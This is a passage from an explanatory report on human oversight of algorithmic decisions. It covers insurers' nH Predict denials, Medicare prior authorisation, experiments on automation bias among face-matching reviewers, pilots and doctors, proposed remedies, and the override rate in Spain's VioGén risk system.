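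The lawsuit against UnitedHealth over nH Predict may eventually produce the real number. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. Those claims allege that UnitedHealth broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to hand over documents on why it developed nH Predict, how it evaluated and paid the staff who make recommendations, and what its internal AI Review Board knew. The company does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. The court did not rule on whether the tool decides coverage.

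The case has moved slowly. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) says that no fact witness had been deposed by August and again calls the allegation false. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027.

### Did the software raise the denial rate?

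Insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve care before a patient receives it. Senate investigators found that UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of such requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Over the same period, the refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% to 12.6%, while the rate across all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%.

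naviHealth took over these requests during 2021, which makes nH Predict an obvious suspect. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator using the tool "to determine optimal" placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate that the document was mistaken if it implied that the tool decided on admissions. But its court filing says that coordinators have not used nH Predict in any part of prior authorisation since May 2023, which suggests that some of them did so earlier.

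Other figures show that insurers can have high denial rates without nH Predict. UnitedHealth says that it does not use the tool for long-term care hospitals or inpatient rehabilitation, and the Minnesota court found nothing to contradict this. Yet naviHealth refused 73% and 68% of requests for these two types of care in June 2024, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Humana, another large insurer, refused post-acute care over 16 times as often as care in general in 2022, and the Senate investigators could not establish how much it used predictive software. Cost pressure and strict instructions to staff would explain high denial rates at least as well as the tool.

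A different UnitedHealthcare tool provides more direct evidence. In early 2021 the company tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed a person. According to minutes of an internal meeting, the test led to faster reviews and more denials, and the extra denials were due to evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed.

UnitedHealthcare may be right, since software that finds a disqualifying fact in a long medical file can improve a review. But denials would also rise if the software highlighted reasons for refusal and reviewers had to find the reasons for approval themselves. To find out which explanation was correct, the company could have asked independent doctors to judge a sample of the same requests without seeing the software's output.

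### Few appeals, many reversals

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests for nursing-facility care that 19 insurers received in June 2024. The office, which audits the US health department, published a companion report on the two costlier types of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) combines the results. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

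| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Out of 1,000 requests for a nursing facility, insurers refused 120. About 22 of the refused patients appealed, and all but one won. The share of denials that were wrong was 17% if none of the 98 patients who didn't appeal had a good case, and 95% if their cases were as good as those of the patients who appealed.

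Michigan's experience suggests that failure to appeal is poor evidence that a person had a weak case, and a frail hospital patient may be even less able to appeal than someone out of work. But some patients may have recovered faster than their doctors expected and had no reason to object.

A successful appeal does not prove that the denial was a mistake. KFF points out that if an insurer upholds its decision, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there would hurt the plan's quality rating. Insurers may reverse denials to avoid that. They have the same incentive with long-term care hospitals, yet most of those appeals failed, perhaps because insurers fight harder when a stay costs about $43,000, compared with $16,000 in a nursing facility. Missing paperwork could also explain successful appeals. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed collecting better clinical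 information at the start to avoid appeals.

A better way to measure errors is to have experts review a sample of denials, whether or not the patients appealed. The inspector general did this for 2019, according to the Senate report, and found that 13% of refused requests met Medicare's rules, or an estimated 84,812 requests over the whole year. The sample covered all types of care and predates most of the increase at UnitedHealthcare, so the true rate for nursing facilities in 2024 could be much higher. But the gap between 13% and the 95% success rate of appeals shows that it would be misleading to treat the success rate as an error rate for all denials.

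naviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests in the 2024 audit. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers did the work themselves, and patients won 97% of their appeals against its denials. UnitedHealth's own figure was 99.7%, according to Becker's. None of this measures nH Predict, because by UnitedHealth's account the tool had left these reviews a year earlier. It does suggest that a doctor's signature on a refusal was a weak safeguard, since only doctors could issue naviHealth's denials and the insurers withdrew nearly all the ones that patients challenged.

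KFF reports that an initial denial delayed care by five or six days on average. A patient recovering from a stroke can't get those days of therapy back, and many patients also have to pay part of the bill for the extra time in hospital.

### The WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 it began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six private companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments, including skin substitutes and some knee operations, are medically necessary. The trial could affect nearly 6.5 million patients, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* (2026). PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests Algorithms to Streamline Prior Authorization* notes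 that clinicians make the final decision on denials.

The public doesn't know enough about the companies' software to say whether it produces probabilities, applies rules or does something else. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued in March for more information. The companies receive a share of the spending they avert, but Medicare says it will penalise them for inappropriate denials.

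In early results from Texas, about 62% of requests received initial approval, and the figure rose to 84% after doctors had reviewed the rest, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Doctors therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that had failed at first, or 58%, so they were not simply confirming the initial result.

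It is not known whether they approved the right 22. A high reversal rate can mean that reviewers are careful, that the first stage is poor, or both. The delay may also harm patients whose requests eventually succeed. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, published by Senator Cantwell's office, reports longer waits at 16 hospitals in Washington State, but Cantwell opposes the trial and the data come from the state's hospital association. The Texas figures cover a short period in one state, and technical faults affected the start. In May, Democrats in Congress introduced resolutions to repeal the trial.

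### What auditors can see

The biggest advantage of an audit is that it supplies the denominator for an error rate. A review of a large share of MiDAS's 53,633 fraud findings can give an error rate for that system, whereas the sixteen known wrongful arrests cannot give one for face recognition. But the data must be collected in useful detail, and Medicare Advantage insurers do not yet have to report denials by type of care. Medicare started a pilot to gather these figures in 2026 and expects to require them from 2027, but KFF estimates that they will not be available for several years.

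Auditors and legislators with legal powers can also obtain instructions to staff, which rarely appear in an individual's file. The Senate investigators reviewed more than 280,000 pages from three insurers. They found that Humana had trained its reviewers in 2021 to ask "surprise questions" of doctors who recommended long-term care hospitals, and had stressed the high cost of such care. Its denial rate for these hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. One of its lead medical directors wanted new wording in its decision templates to help the company "uphold a denial on appeal".

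CVS, the third insurer, tested a predictive model built to "Maximize Approvals" and concluded that it threatened profits by approving too many requests that the company thought it should refuse. In 2022 CVS also postponed a plan to require fewer authorisations because it would have lost too much in savings. To the patient, a refusal looks like a medical judgement, and they could not tell even from their complete records that the company had weighed the value of refusals in advance.

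Staffing figures, such as UnitedHealth's 122 medical directors, are hard to get from a single case. The number of staff limits how much attention each file can receive, so a records check could show that a department is too small to review its cases properly, whatever its policy is.

Audits usually start from decisions that the institution has recorded, so they miss people who gave up before applying. Most of the figures in this section also concern refusals. An agency would need to know how many of its approvals were wrong, too, to set a sensible threshold, and neither Michigan's review nor the inspector general's reports on appeals measured that.

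Auditors also can't easily tell what influenced a reviewer. CVS told the Senate that its reviewers could see the software's recommendations when they denied a request, but were not directed to look at them or base their decisions on them. The denials alone don't show how many reviewers looked at the recommendations anyway.

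## Controlled experiments on people who check machine output

Researchers can test whether a machine's recommendation influences reviewers by randomly assigning the recommendation each reviewer sees. The files are otherwise identical, so any consistent difference in the answers must come from the recommendation. Most of these experiments use volunteers, but a few have tested passport officers, fingerprint examiners, pilots, doctors and civil servants.

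### Scores, rankings and labels

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 American adults a surveillance photo of a robber and photos of three men whom a face search had supposedly returned. The researchers had found the three men's photos online, and all three were presumably innocent. They randomly assigned the men confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84.

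Participants rated how much each man looked like the robber, from 1 to 7. The man with the 98 averaged 4.21, the man with the 90 averaged 3.58, and the man with the 84 averaged 3.20. Participants therefore thought the same face looked more like the robber's when it had a higher number next to it.

The scores had no clear effect on whom people picked as the robber. Of the 110 participants who picked someone, 34.5% chose the man scored 98, 31.8% the man scored 90 and 33.6% the man scored 84. According to the paper's discussion, automation bias impeded identification, but these figures don't support that. They don't rule it out either, because with 110 choices the margin of error is about nine percentage points.

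A second task replaced the scores with a line of biography. One man had supposedly committed similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one had served in the Coast Guard. This time the picks did change, and 51.2% of those who picked someone chose the man said to have committed similar crimes. Another 26.2% chose the man who could not have done it because he was in prison. The faces in this task were Black and those in the first were white, so it is unclear whether biography influences people more than numbers do, or whether the mostly white participants found the second set of faces harder.

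The participants were lay people, and many paid little attention. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who failed a check for carelessness, but they kept everyone because only 21 of the 149 passed. Carelessness may have hidden a larger effect, since people who don't notice a score can't follow it. But it could also have exaggerated the effect on the ratings, if people who barely looked at the faces relied on the score instead. Either way, almost three quarters picked an innocent man in the first task, although they could have answered "none of them".

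Professionals make different identifications when the software's ranking changes. Fingerprint software returns a ranked list of possible matches, much as a face search does. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (*Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, 2012) moved the matching print up or down in lists that 23 examiners reviewed as part of their normal casework. The examiners were more likely to miss the matching print when it was lower on the list. They also made more false identifications near the top of the list, even when the matching print was lower down.

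In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested Australian passport officers on lists of eight faces that software had picked from a database of over a million. The officers had 18 seconds to find an applicant's earlier photo in each list or decide that it was not there. Officers who check such lists as part of their job got 48.1% right, and untrained people, mostly students, got 47.6%. The earlier photo was missing from half the lists, so answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% but detected no fraud.

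The test was hard because a third of the applicants were children and the two photos of an adult were almost ten years apart on average. Seven specialist examiners still scored 69.1%. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, and length of service did not predict accuracy within either group of staff. The experiment did not vary the information the software gave people, so these errors show how difficult the comparison is but do not measure automation bias.

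Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how much a suggested answer biases people who compare faces. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 pairs of faces on paper. Some volunteers saw each pair with a label, "same person" or "different people", that supposedly came from a computer or from another human. Each pair had the right label for half of these volunteers and the wrong one for the rest. When the photos showed two different people, volunteers wrongly judged them to be the same person 25% of the time if the label was "same person", 17% if it was "different people" and 19% if there was no label.

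A label could have this effect in two ways. It could distract people from the photos, or it could change how much likeness they require before they answer "same". Signal detection theory, a method for analysing such judgements, separates the two. Let *H* be the share of true matches that people call the same, *F* the share of non-matches that they call the same, and *z* the function that converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Then

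sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Sensitivity measures how well people tell the two kinds of pair apart, and the criterion measures how much likeness they demand before calling two faces a match. In Howard and colleagues' data, sensitivity was 1.24 with the label "same" and 1.38 with "different", a difference within the margin of error. The criterion was 0.05 with "same" and 0.27 with "different". The volunteers apparently told the pairs apart equally well with either label but required less likeness when the label was "same".

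A reviewer should give a lot of weight to software that is right 97% of the time, so needing less convincing to agree with it can be reasonable. The labels in this experiment were worthless, but the volunteers had no way of knowing that. This reliance becomes a problem when a judge treats the reviewer's agreement as a second, independent opinion.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much a reviewer's agreement should raise confidence in a match. Without labels, volunteers answered "same" for 70% of true matches and 19% of non-matches, so they were 3.7 times as likely to give that answer for a true match. When pairs were labelled "same", the shares rose to 72% and 25%, and the ratio fell to 2.9. If a candidate has a 20% probability of being the right person, a reviewer's "same" raises it to 48% without the label and 42% with it, so the bias lowers the result by six percentage points.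 Even without the label, a volunteer's answer would have left the identification uncertain, because unfamiliar faces are hard to compare.

### Reviewers who are less accurate than the software

Psychologists at the University of Stirling asked whether people and software do better together than either does alone. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), British volunteers judged 84 pairs of faces on their own, then another 84 with the software's answer on the screen. In the first of five experiments, the software was right on 97.6% of pairs, and the researchers told the volunteers so.

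On 84 pairs, the volunteers got about 75% right alone (roughly 21 errors) and 83% with the software's help (roughly 14 errors), while the software itself made two errors. With a similarity score shown alongside the software's answer, they got about 87% right, but the further gain was not significant. People overruled many of the software's correct answers and also accepted wrong ones.

In the last experiment, the researchers made the software's errors easy to spot by having it err only on pairs that about 90% or more of unaided people had judged correctly. Volunteers who caught those errors and followed the software on every other pair would have come close to a perfect score. Instead, the volunteers scored 83%, while the software alone scored 90.5%. They also did worse on the easy pairs when they saw the software's wrong answer than when they didn't.

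However, people seem to have noticed when the software was poor. Software that was right only 55% of the time did not reduce their accuracy, even when they had heard only that it would be right on "most" pairs.

Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, found a limit to this ability. With fairly easy pairs of faces, a program that was wrong 95% of the time lowered people's accuracy only from 64% to 61%. With harder pairs, accuracy fell from 54% to 38%, and people rated a bad program about as useful as a good one. Each group had only 20 people, and nobody would deploy a program that bad. But reviewers presumably need help most on hard cases, where they are least able to tell whether the help is good.

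Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, ran three more face-matching experiments. In the first, the software was right about 93% of the time, and participants did 19.3% better when it was right than when it was wrong. Part of this gap may arise because the wrong answers were the software's real mistakes, and pairs that are hard for the software may also be hard for people. Howard and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same pair different labels, and they found a smaller effect. As a group, people with software again did worse than the software alone, although some individuals did better.

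In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) used software that made no errors, so every disagreement with it was a mistake. None of the participants matched its accuracy.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were clearest in tasks that called for a decision, and combinations tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI alone.

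An institution can therefore describe the same result as a success or a failure. The Stirling volunteers scored eight points higher than unaided people but 14 points lower than the software alone. Neither comparison shows whether to have a reviewer, because people in these experiments could do well by agreeing with the software. Doing so every time would have scored 97.6% in the first Stirling experiment. The volunteers saw only the two photos the software had, so they could add little, whereas the investigator in Robert Dillon's case could also ask where he lived.

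### Pilots, aircraft spotters and doctors

Much of the research on automation bias goes back to aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer that monitored the flight and recommended actions, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The students knew that the computer could be wrong and that their instruments could not. When the computer failed to alert them to an event that the instruments showed, they responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the computer. Students followed the computer's recommendation in about 65% of cases where the instruments contradicted it.

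Psychologists call the first kind of mistake an omission error and the second a commission error. A wrongful arrest after a face search is a commission error. If nobody visits a child in danger because the risk score was low, that is an omission error. Omission errors are harder to notice because nobody takes any action.

The computer also modestly improved performance on all the other events, according to *Automation*, a report on this research for NASA. Suppose the computer misses one event in 20, and people's response to that event drops by 38 points, as it did in the experiment. A gain of two points on each of the other 19 would make up for the drop if every event mattered equally, but not if the missed event were an engine fire.

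Professional pilots made both kinds of error in simulators too. They were also likely to remember warning signs that had not been there but would have fitted the computer's message. A reviewer may therefore sincerely describe a check that never happened, so courts have reason to be cautious when an officer testifies about how carefully he compared two faces.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to targeting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft, then showed them a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and let them change their answer. People who knew least about AI were somewhat reluctant to use it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too readily, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. If soldiers are similar, a short introduction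 to AI could make them worse reviewers than no introduction at all. But the study can't establish what training would do, because it tested members of the public and compared people who already differed in knowledge.

Wrong machine suggestions can mislead even experienced experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which the researchers had made wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience protected them only partly.

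Doctors have made similar mistakes with language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from a language model on six written cases. Half the doctors got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who got sound advice. All 44 had taken a course in using AI that covered checking its output.

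Ethan Goh and colleagues found the opposite problem in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), where doctors made little use of good advice. Fifty doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. Both trials used models that are now well out of date. If newer models make fewer mistakes, doctors lose more by ignoring them but also get less practice in catching errors.

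### Evidence against a general bias

The strongest evidence against automation bias in government comes from the Netherlands. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in which people made a decision with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. The first had 605 participants, the second had 904, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

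The third experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made the civil servants unusually wary. But the scandal can't explain why the first two experiments had the same result.

Howard and colleagues' volunteers were also equally influenced by computer and human labels, although more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people whether each of 80 faces was real or synthetic. On average, participants' answers agreed with the advice on 48.4 faces when it supposedly came from AI and on 46.9 when it supposedly came from humans, a difference that was not significant.

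These results count against the idea that people defer more to machines than to human experts, but they don't show that reviewers catch a machine's errors. If people defer to a wrong expert as readily as to a wrong algorithm, a comparison between the two will find no difference, however much they defer. Howard and colleagues found that wrong labels sway people, which is the effect that matters for an arrest. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not test for that effect.

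Pearson and colleagues conclude that participants used the advice strategically, because they agreed with correct advice on about 13 more faces than with wrong advice. But people who ignored the advice would also show such a gap, since anyone who judges faces better than chance will agree more often with correct answers. The advice was right on 40 faces and wrong on 40. In an earlier study, people without advice got about 72% of these faces right. At that rate, someone who ignored the advice would agree with it on 29 faces where it was right and 11 where it was wrong, a gap of 18. The smaller actual gap suggests that the advice did some harm, although the comparison with an earlier group is rough.

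The evidence that people reject good advice is much better. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human. The Stirling volunteers overruled software they knew was 97.6% accurate.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that professional radiologists in an experiment made two errors when using AI predictions. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view, and they treated the two as independent even though both came largely from the same X-ray. AI predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses, but information about the patient's history did. This fits the case for independent evidence, because the history included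 information that the X-ray could not show.

The same person can rely on a machine too much in some cases and too little in others, so a general instruction to trust it less may only replace one error with the other. Reviewers mostly lack a way to tell which of the machine's answers are wrong.

### Which remedies worked

A common proposal is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other designs on decisions about food in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think first than when they saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Participants liked the most effective designs least. Kokje and colleagues mention early results from face matching, in which deciding first changed how much people relied on the software but made no significant difference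 to overall accuracy.

Deciding before seeing the advice is also not enough when a task is hard. Everyone in Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues' experiment did this, including the people whose accuracy fell from 54% to 38%. Their accuracy might have fallen further if they had seen the advice first, but the experiment had no such group. Deciding first does leave a record, so if an officer changes "probably not" to "yes" after seeing a score of 93, a judge can find out what changed his mind.

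Another option is to combine the separate judgements of people and software in a weighted average, so that the reviewer doesn't make the final decision. Carragher and Hancock cite studies that did this. The average can be more accurate than either people or software alone, which is not true of most arrangements in which a person sees the software's answer and then decides. It works best when people and software make different mistakes, but some of their mistakes are the same. Rules that require a human to make the final decision would also have to change.

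The effect of hiding the similarity score depends on what reviewers see instead. In Kokje and colleagues' third experiment, people who saw a score as well as a yes-or-no answer did about 1% better overall and felt surer of their decisions, but were no better at rejecting wrong answers. Mueller and colleagues found that people were equally accurate with a score alone and a yes-or-no answer alone, but the yes-or-no answer made them readier to see a match and overconfident on difficult pairs. A police force that removes the score but keeps the word "match" could therefore make things worse.

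Hiding the software's scores and any biography from reviewers would prevent both from influencing their decisions. In the first two Stirling experiments, this would have lowered accuracy by eight to ten points, because the software was usually right. The loss should be smaller in a police search, where the software makes most of its contribution by choosing the candidates. Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding both, at least until the reviewer has recorded a decision, but they did not test this.

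Some fingerprint examiners have proposed shuffling the candidate list. Dror and colleagues' results suggest that this would stop the software's top-ranked candidate from benefiting from its position. But examiners missed more true matches further down the list, and shuffling would move many true matches there. An agency that shuffles its lists would have to give examiners time to look at every candidate with equal care.

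Having to justify a decision helps some people. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), students who expected to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors with an automated aid. Professional pilots did not improve significantly when researchers made them accountable. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. A form that asks for reasons is therefore a weak safeguard by itself, especially if "software match" is an acceptable answer.

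Warnings have had mixed results. In an experiment by Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann that Kokje and colleagues describe, people told to ignore the software's labels were still influenced by them and did better when the labels were right. Telling people how accurate the software was made no significant difference in the Stirling experiments, and neither did claims of 95% or 70% accuracy in those by Kokje and colleagues.

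More specific warnings worked better. In a later flight study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, because a warning about bad recommendations gives people a reason to check the ones they receive, but doesn't help them notice when the computer has failed to make one. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues told some participants each time the program changed, without revealing whether the new one was better or worse. On the easier pairs, a program that got steadily worse lowered accuracy by four points among people who got no notice and by one point among those who did. On harder pairs, the notice made little difference. Such notices are easy to give, but with 20 people in each group, their benefit is uncertain.

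In the flight study, two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the computer had missed and to follow it when it was wrong. This weakens the case for policies that rely on a colleague's confirmation, unless the colleague works separately. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that the second examiner should not know what the first one decided.

Planted test cases could show how well a reviewer is doing. White and colleagues propose slipping known matches into passport officers' lists, and Dror and colleagues' experiment showed that researchers can do something similar in ordinary casework. The Australian officers checked about 60 lists a day, so one planted list a day would add less than 2% to their work. If an officer failed 15 of 50 planted cases over ten weeks, the office could be fairly confident only that the true failure rate was between 17% and 43%. An office with 20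 officers would have 1,000 results in the same time, enough to measure its overall failure rate to within about three percentage points.

For police searches, Stewart and Kukucka suggest that the candidate list include the faces of some people who cannot be guilty, such as someone who died before the crime. Every face on an ordinary list is a possible suspect, so a wrong choice looks like a lead. An officer who picks one of these planted faces has clearly made a mistake. The agency would have to remove the planted faces before anyone acted on them, and it would need enough convincing ones that staff could not learn to recognise them.

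Some evidence suggests that planted errors would also make people more careful. Fysh and Bindemann found that after a run of correct labels, with feedback, people made more mistakes when wrong labels appeared. Other experiments suggest that seeing an aid fail affects people more strongly than seeing it work. These findings don't show whether the effect would last for years in an office, or whether staff would also come to distrust the software's correct answers.

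Accuracy also depends on who does the checking. The specialist examiners scored about 21 points higher than the other passport officers, but there were only seven of them, and they may have been unusually good at matching faces before they started the job. White and colleagues suggest testing staff and giving the work to those who do well, which would help whether the examiners' skill came from talent or training. Agencies that now let any officer review a search would bear most of the cost.

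### Pressure, careers and caseload

Participants in these experiments rarely have anything at stake. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues paid a 30% bonus to people who got more than 80% of the pairs right, and Kokje and colleagues cite early evidence that such incentives reduce overreliance. An officer who knows that a mistake could put someone in jail might take more care than a volunteer.

People at work can also have incentives to accept the machine's answer. A claims reviewer who overrules a denial costs the company money, and a detective who drops a promising match still has an unsolved case. An officer who releases a suspect flagged by the software has to explain why if the man attacks someone, while an officer who follows the software when it is wrong can put some of the blame on it. Online experiments can't measure how strongly these incentives influence people, because the volunteers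 have no career to protect.

Volunteers also have no supervisor who wants the queue cleared. The Stirling sessions took about 18 minutes and the passport officers' sessions about 40. A reviewer who does the same work for years may get quicker at spotting errors, or may stop looking for them. The passport study imposed a time limit on everyone, so it doesn't show how much the limit reduced accuracy. To study caseload properly, researchers would have to randomly assign reviewers to light or heavy workloads for months and then check which of their decisions were right.

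Errors are also much too common in most experiments. White and colleagues included the applicant's earlier photo in half of the lists, but cite an estimate that only one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. An officer checking 60 lists a day would see one about every seven working days. People may miss more when there is so little to find, although experiments on this disagree. Mueller and colleagues reduced the share of mismatches to 10%, and Kokje and colleagues to 5%, which is still 20 times the estimated rate of passport fraud.

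Experimenters always know the correct answer, and they tell some participants whether they were right. But a reviewer at an insurer may never hear what happened to a patient who did not appeal. Without that feedback, even a conscientious reviewer has little chance to learn which of the machine's recommendations to doubt.

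## Field data on how often officials depart from a score

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer overrides 30. A reviewer who overrides only wrong recommendations catches 30 errors, while one who picks at random catches 1.5 on average. The override rate is 3% in both cases, so a low rate alone does not prove rubber-stamping.

If each recommendation is either yes or no, the first reviewer cuts the number of wrong decisions to 20, from 50 without review. The second raises it to 77, because they fix only 1.5 wrong recommendations and reverse 28.5 right ones.

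The override rate does limit how many errors a reviewer can correct, since someone who overrides 30 of 1,000 recommendations can't correct more than 30 errors. If most of the machine's findings are wrong, as in Michigan's MiDAS system, a reviewer with a 3% override rate leaves most of the errors uncorrected. An agency that doesn't know the machine's error rate could have someone recheck the 30 overrides and a random 200 of the 970 recommendations the reviewer accepted. For the first reviewer, all 30 overrides would prove right, and about four of the 200 accepted recommendations would be wrong. For the second, only one or two overrides would prove right, and about ten of the 200 would be wrong.

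This check requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, which is difficult when they are forecasts.

### VioGén and the 95% figure

Police in most of Spain have used the VioGén system since 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a current or former partner. An officer fills in a form about the couple and the violence. The software then adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection the police provide. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, describes 35 indicators on the form and five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. Officers could raise the level but not lower it.

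Police left the score unchanged in 95% of cases, according to Eticas, which takes the figure from a 2014 thesis. Police have since replaced the form that produces the score more than once. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which carries *New York Times* reporting, quotes officials giving the same figure ten years later. The officials may have measured the rate again or repeated the old number.

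Eticas concludes that officers are delegating their judgement to the system. Some probably are, but the 95% figure doesn't establish it. Officers who thought a level was too high could not change it, so their disagreement could not show up in the figure. Officers also supply the answers that produce the level, and under the current rules they can fill in the form again as often as necessary for up to 72 hours before it becomes final. An officer who thinks a woman is in more danger than the software indicates can ask more questions and enter new answers, and nobody would count that as an override.

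*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin in a US police department and a criminal court. They saw staff resist algorithmic tools or shift their discretion to less visible parts of the job.

According to research cited by Eticas, Spanish officers relied more on the automatic risk level when the pandemic increased their workload. The mix of cases may also have changed during lockdowns, but officers with less time would be expected to check it less carefully.

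Deaths after low scores have attracted the most criticism. By 2024, current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén. The Star reports that in a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk. But about 87% of active cases in 2021 were at those two levels. The 13% rated medium or above accounted for 44% of the deaths, so women in those cases were killed at roughly five times the rate of women at the lower levels. The comparison is rough because the deaths come from many years, but it suggests that officers would be wrong to ignore the risk level.

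The override rate does not show how many risk levels officers should have raised. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book by VioGén's developers, stresses that an assessment estimates a probability and can't predict what a particular man will do. According to Spain's Interior Ministry, about 14% of women at low risk reported being harmed again. If "low" means a 14% risk, those cases are not errors in the score, so there is no count of known mistakes, like the 50 in the opening example, to compare the overrides with.

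Officers with good information could still improve on the form's predictions. *Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* followed 7,147 complaints for 320 days and found that 14.3% were followed by another report to police. The rate was 17% for the women the form had flagged and 9% for the rest. Police protection may have narrowed the gap by preventing some attacks on flagged women, but the form still left much of the variation in repeat reports unexplained.

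Spain removed the negligible risk level on 30 June 2025, under an instruction from the interior ministry's security department (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025). One reason was that some women at that level had later suffered serious attacks. Officers can still raise the level but not lower it, based on signs that the form's indicators do not capture.

Raising a woman's risk level creates more work for the police. They must reassess a high-risk case within seven days, but a low-risk case within 60 or 90, depending on whether a court order is in force. An officer who moves a woman from low to high commits the unit to at least eight times as many reassessments, as well as more protection. When the developers set the cut-offs for an earlier form, they also considered how many women the police had the resources to protect. An officer may leave a level unchanged because the unit has nobody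 to spare, not because they trust the software or think the level is right.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job offices used a computer-scored interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but rarely did. Critics attributed this to lack of time and fear of supervisors, among other things. Those are good reasons to suspect that clerks were rubber-stamping the profiles, but proving it would require knowing how many of the unchanged profiles were wrong.

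### A software fault in Allegheny County

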